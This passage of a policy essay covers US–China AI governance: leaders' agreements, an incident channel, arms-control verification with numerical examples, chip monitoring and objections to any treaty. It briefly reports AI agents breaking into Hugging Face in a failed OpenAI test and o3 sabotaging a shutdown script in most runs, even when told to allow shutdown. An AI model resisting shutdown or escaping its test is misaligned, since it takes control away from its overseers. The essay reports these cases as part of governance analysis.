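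Bessent, his Treasury Secretary, sounded keener. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech of 10 November in which he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a first step towards the shared testing methods that rival laboratories would need, although China has no direct equivalent of CAISI to take part. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, does not mention such an exchange, but says Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

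The day after that meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed on military AI. He described the agreement in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the other two might not. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement, and neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). An inspector could not check whether either side was keeping the agreement, because nobody has settled what would break it.

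Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel could do

In mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

If the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have suspected the NSA. The American government could have used the channel to explain that the intruder was an OpenAI test that had gone wrong, but only once it knew this itself, and OpenAI did not announce it until ten days after the break-in. A useful channel would therefore need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents to their governments quickly.

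Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the message, because a state could use the same channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. To rule this out, Chinese investigators would want the agents' logs and written reasoning, much as METR did, and OpenAI and the American government would have to decide how much to show them.

Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts see room for cooperation on shared cybersecurity weaknesses and crisis management. These are sensible places to begin, since a country gives up little by sending a warning. An agreement to limit AI would require much more access, and arms control usually fails over access.

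### How much access is enough?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman sought to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If exposing cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give, the states make no deal, even when both would prefer one.

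The problem is worst when satellites and other remote methods are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and look like little else, so a rival can watch them from above. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

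A numerical example may help. It is a simplification and not Coe and Vaynman's own model. Let *a*, between 0 and 1, be the amount of access, and suppose that it equals the chance of catching a cheat. Cheating is worth 3 to a state and punishment costs it 10. Cheating doesn't pay if

3 − 10*a* ≤ 0, so *a* ≥ 0.3

The deal is worth 2 to a state that keeps it, but inspectors learn things that could hurt that state, at a cost of 5*a*. The state will accept the deal only if

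2 − 5*a* ≥ 0, so *a* ≤ 0.4

Any amount of access from 0.3 to 0.4 deters cheating and is still acceptable to the state. If the loss from exposure is 8*a* instead, the state will accept no more than 0.25, which is too little to deter cheating, so no deal is possible.

| Assumptions | Least access that deters cheating | Most access the state accepts | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure costs 5*a* | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes |
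| Exposure costs 8*a* | 0.30 | 0.25 | No |
| Exposure costs 8*a*, but punishment costs 15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Better-designed inspections cut the cost of exposure from 8*a* to 6*a* | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Exposure costs 5*a*, but cheating is worth 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No |

Heavier punishment can make up for poor access, but it is hard to punish a great power. The last row may describe AI best. If a state believes that a secret lead in AI would let it dominate its rivals for good, cheating becomes much more valuable, so inspections have to be tighter.

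The two states may also have different secrets to protect. If one would lose 5*a* from exposure and the other 8*a*, the larger loss sets the limit and there is no deal.

Some kinds of access expose much less than others. Counting a data centre's power lines from a satellite, for example, exposes much less than reading its training records. Negotiators would look for kinds of access that reveal a lot about cheating while exposing little else.

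### Declaring large training runs

Daley applies this reasoning to a specific agreement. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a stated amount of computing on certain chips, and let others monitor it. Undeclared or unmonitored runs above that threshold would be illegal. The agreement would prevent surprises without stopping anyone from building a more powerful model.

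Each state would pass laws requiring its AI companies, cloud providers and large data centres to keep records that are hard to falsify. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with inventories of chips. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for a supervised visit. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

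Both countries might want such an agreement if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither thinks a short lead would become permanent. A government that expected to win the race outright would have no reason to warn its rival. Daley acknowledges that he assumes a shared interest in warning without proving that it exists. His agreement also covers only the two countries, while a real one would need the cooperation of other states with large data centres.

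The warning would have to come quickly. Suppose that the threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that a cluster has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The cluster would reach the threshold in

10^26 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

A secretariat that received quarterly records might learn of a secret training run only two months after it ended. By then the state could have copied the model to other computers. Daley therefore wants chips that report during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

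A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to a third of the previous year's level each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The cluster would finish that run in just over three days, and no declaration would be required. The threshold would not cover improvements to a finished model either. Daley accepts that computing is a temporary stand-in for capability, but defends its use because a large training run is still a visible industrial event that needs chips, electricity and coordination.

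### Why better monitoring can make a deal harder

To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers would also show how quickly a country can gather computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites work for the military. Even bare totals can reveal a lot when analysts combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. A state also has to consider what its rival's future AI models might extract from records it hands over today.

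Daley describes a feedback loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict the data it provides. The other state is then less certain that the first is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up the loop because it helps monitors learn secrets as well as catch violations.

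In the numerical example, better analysis lets inspectors learn more from each unit of access. If it doubles both the chance of catching a cheat and the damage from exposure, the state can halve the access it gives and return both to their earlier levels. If it increases the damage more than the chance of detection, the range of possible deals shrinks. Better monitoring technology therefore helps only if it increases what inspectors learn about violations more than what they learn about everything else.

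The demand for stricter checks may be sincere or tactical. During the nuclear test ban negotiations, engineers knew that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, supporters assumed it would be hard, and both could find technical arguments. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, expects the same over AI, with someone always able to describe a way of hiding a training run and treat it as proof that the agreement is worthless.

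His main remedy is what he calls "filterability". The system should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, because inspectors' promises to ignore the secrets they see are not enough. The secure enclave that tested Google's model on secret questions is a small example of filterability, because it released only the results that both sides had agreed to share.

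Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot in combination. Asking once whether a data centre exceeded a threshold last month reveals very little. But if monitors may choose a new threshold each time they ask, they can halve the range of possible values with every question, and ten questions narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original size. The parties would have to fix the questions in advance, limit how often anyone could ask them, and test what the combined answers reveal.

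Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, according to Daley. He doesn't think this shows filtering would work across a whole agreement against a determined state. A filter also couldn't stop intelligence agencies from combining the agreed answers with what they learn elsewhere. But even an imperfect filter could make a deal possible if it reduced the harm from exposure from 8*a* to 6*a*.

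Daley also suggests that experts from both sides test these doubts. They would agree in advance what kind of cheating worried them, try it, have others repeat the work and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel that both governments trusted would handle the dangerous details. Scientists spent two decades doing something similar for nuclear tests, developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI experts would have to work much faster, in short cycles that could begin before any treaty negotiations.

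### What chip monitoring adds

Laboratories, registries and audits all miss undeclared models. Monitoring chips could help find them, because training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each method missed a violation half the time and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it about 1.6 percent of the time (0.5^6). But the failures might well be related, just as two chemical laboratories can make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty reference library. Some of the devices also don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious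 attacks.

Ben Harack and colleagues, who were very pessimistic about checking AI in weapons in their Oxford Martin study, are more hopeful about data centres. They assume that the states do not trust each other, but judge that the states could still verify many agreements without speculative new technology, some with existing hardware and others after years of investment.

A rival could use chip monitoring to detect a large training run at a certain site, but monitoring can't show what the resulting model can do, so a laboratory would then have to test it. Monitoring also works poorly against small runs and against models that a state has copied or stolen rather than trained.

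Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has twelve authors, from China, the United States and elsewhere. They examine how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

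The methods in the earlier cases fit these headings fairly well. Laboratories and audits are forms of oversight, in which one person examines another's work. Hashes and signed test results are a kind of proof that a rival can check by calculation. Chip monitoring belongs under infrastructure. Each approach can cover some of the others' gaps.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are much less mature than others, and want governments and companies involved in the next stage of research. They also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both trust. China would probably reject a monitoring device designed entirely in California, as Britain eventually rejected Huawei's equipment. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it is useful because people in both countries would already have a common vocabulary if their governments decided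 to negotiate.

### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that the United States should not negotiate limits at all. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the middle section of their article, which contains most of the argument about verification.)

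Even if an AI treaty set identical rules for both countries, it would restrain the United States more than China. American courts would enforce it against American companies, but in China the Communist Party stands above the courts, so the treaty would bind Chinese companies only as far as the party wished. Exposing a secret training run would also be far riskier for a Chinese engineer than for an American one, who could go to a newspaper or to Congress.

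Dodge and Hochberg believe that China is behind in its leading models and in the hardware to run them. Any rule that slows everyone down helps the country that is catching up, particularly if that country cheats. A state that obeys a ban also stops learning about the technology while one that cheats keeps learning, so the honest state may eventually lose the ability to recognise a violation.

They also consider AI unsuited to arms control, which works by counting and capping weapons, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They doubt that cooperation on civilian uses is safe either, given what happened with nuclear technology. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme shared nuclear knowledge for peaceful purposes from the 1950s, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.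 Sharing methods for testing AI, as Bessent proposed, could have a similar effect, since the techniques that reveal a model's dangerous abilities also show how to draw them out.

Dodge and Hochberg's other main precedent is Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about but took no effective action against. Dodge and Hochberg add that the Soviet Union and Russia had a very poor record of keeping arms control treaties.

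Instead of an agreement, they would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and technical talent, while developing American AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the American and allied advantage in these inputs could last five to ten years, and think good policy would make it last ten.

### How far the objections reach

These objections are strongest against a cap on capability. Daley's agreement has no cap, so it wouldn't slow the leader down. It would still give away information, and Daley concedes that the United States would have no reason to sign if it had a real chance of a permanent lead. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI lead lasts. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in the British hacking tests suggest that it may not, even with export controls.

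Dodge and Hochberg could answer that the export controls were evaded too often to be a fair test. They describe a criminal case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services. But they present this evasion as evidence that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, and it would also undermine the export controls they recommend. Both policies need a much better way to locate the chips.

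Versailles supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Germany's rivals detected the cheating but lacked the will to respond, so better inspectors would not have helped. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a mixed precedent. Inspectors watched both sides destroy their missiles, but the United States later accused Russia of building a new missile that the treaty banned, and left the treaty in 2019. Verification allowed the parties to see what was happening but could not make anyone comply. Daley proposes agreeing on the penalties in advance, though a government could still decide after a violation that suspending trade with China was too expensive.

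The difference between the two political systems is a harder problem. Chip monitoring would reduce it somewhat, because a device attached to a chip works the same way in both countries. But it would not make up for China's lack of any real equivalent to the journalists, courts and opposition politicians who might expose an American violation. None of the proposals for technical verification solves this problem. American negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for more intrusive checks in China than they offered at home, and China would have equally good reason to refuse.

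Denying chips to China also leaves some dangers in place. Dodge and Hochberg describe experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to find some way of controlling the spread of the most advanced AI. But a Chinese laboratory working in a hurry on older chips could lose control of an agent, and the United States would want to hear about it. An incident channel would allow China to report such an event without slowing any American company, so few of their objections apply to it.

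### How American conduct looks from China

Beijing publicly welcomed the September agreement, describing dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators had been more suspicious before the summit. Asia Times reports that they thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected the United States to tighten its controls whatever the outcome, and argued that this would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

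Dodge and Hochberg have nearly identical theories that China wants arms control because it is behind. Under either theory, a government that looks eager for an agreement risks appearing weak to its rival.

The Chinese commentators were right about the controls. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition. He also said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, and called Chinese AI models "dangerous".

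The export controls could give China more to lose from verification than the United States has. Under Daley's agreement, China would have to give a joint secretariat inventories of its AI chips. American officials would be eager to see these inventories, which would help them find where their export controls were working and close the gaps that smugglers were using. The United States would also have secrets to protect, mainly its companies' training methods, but nobody is restricting its supply of chips. In the numerical example, the loss from exposure might be 5*a* for the United States and 8*a* for China. Washington could change that by promising not to use compliance data to enforce its export controls, but Beijing would have no obvious way to check whether it kept the promise.

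Chinese officials can also point to Huawei, which lost its British market despite ten years of inspections, and to the hidden code in Anthropic's Claude Code.

In December, the Washington Post reported that a new CIA unit briefs American AI companies on where Chinese AI research is advancing and where it is struggling, and China said it was "gravely concerned", according to Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*. A Chinese negotiator who read that report would have to assume that anything American inspectors learned about a Chinese training run could soon reach an American competitor.
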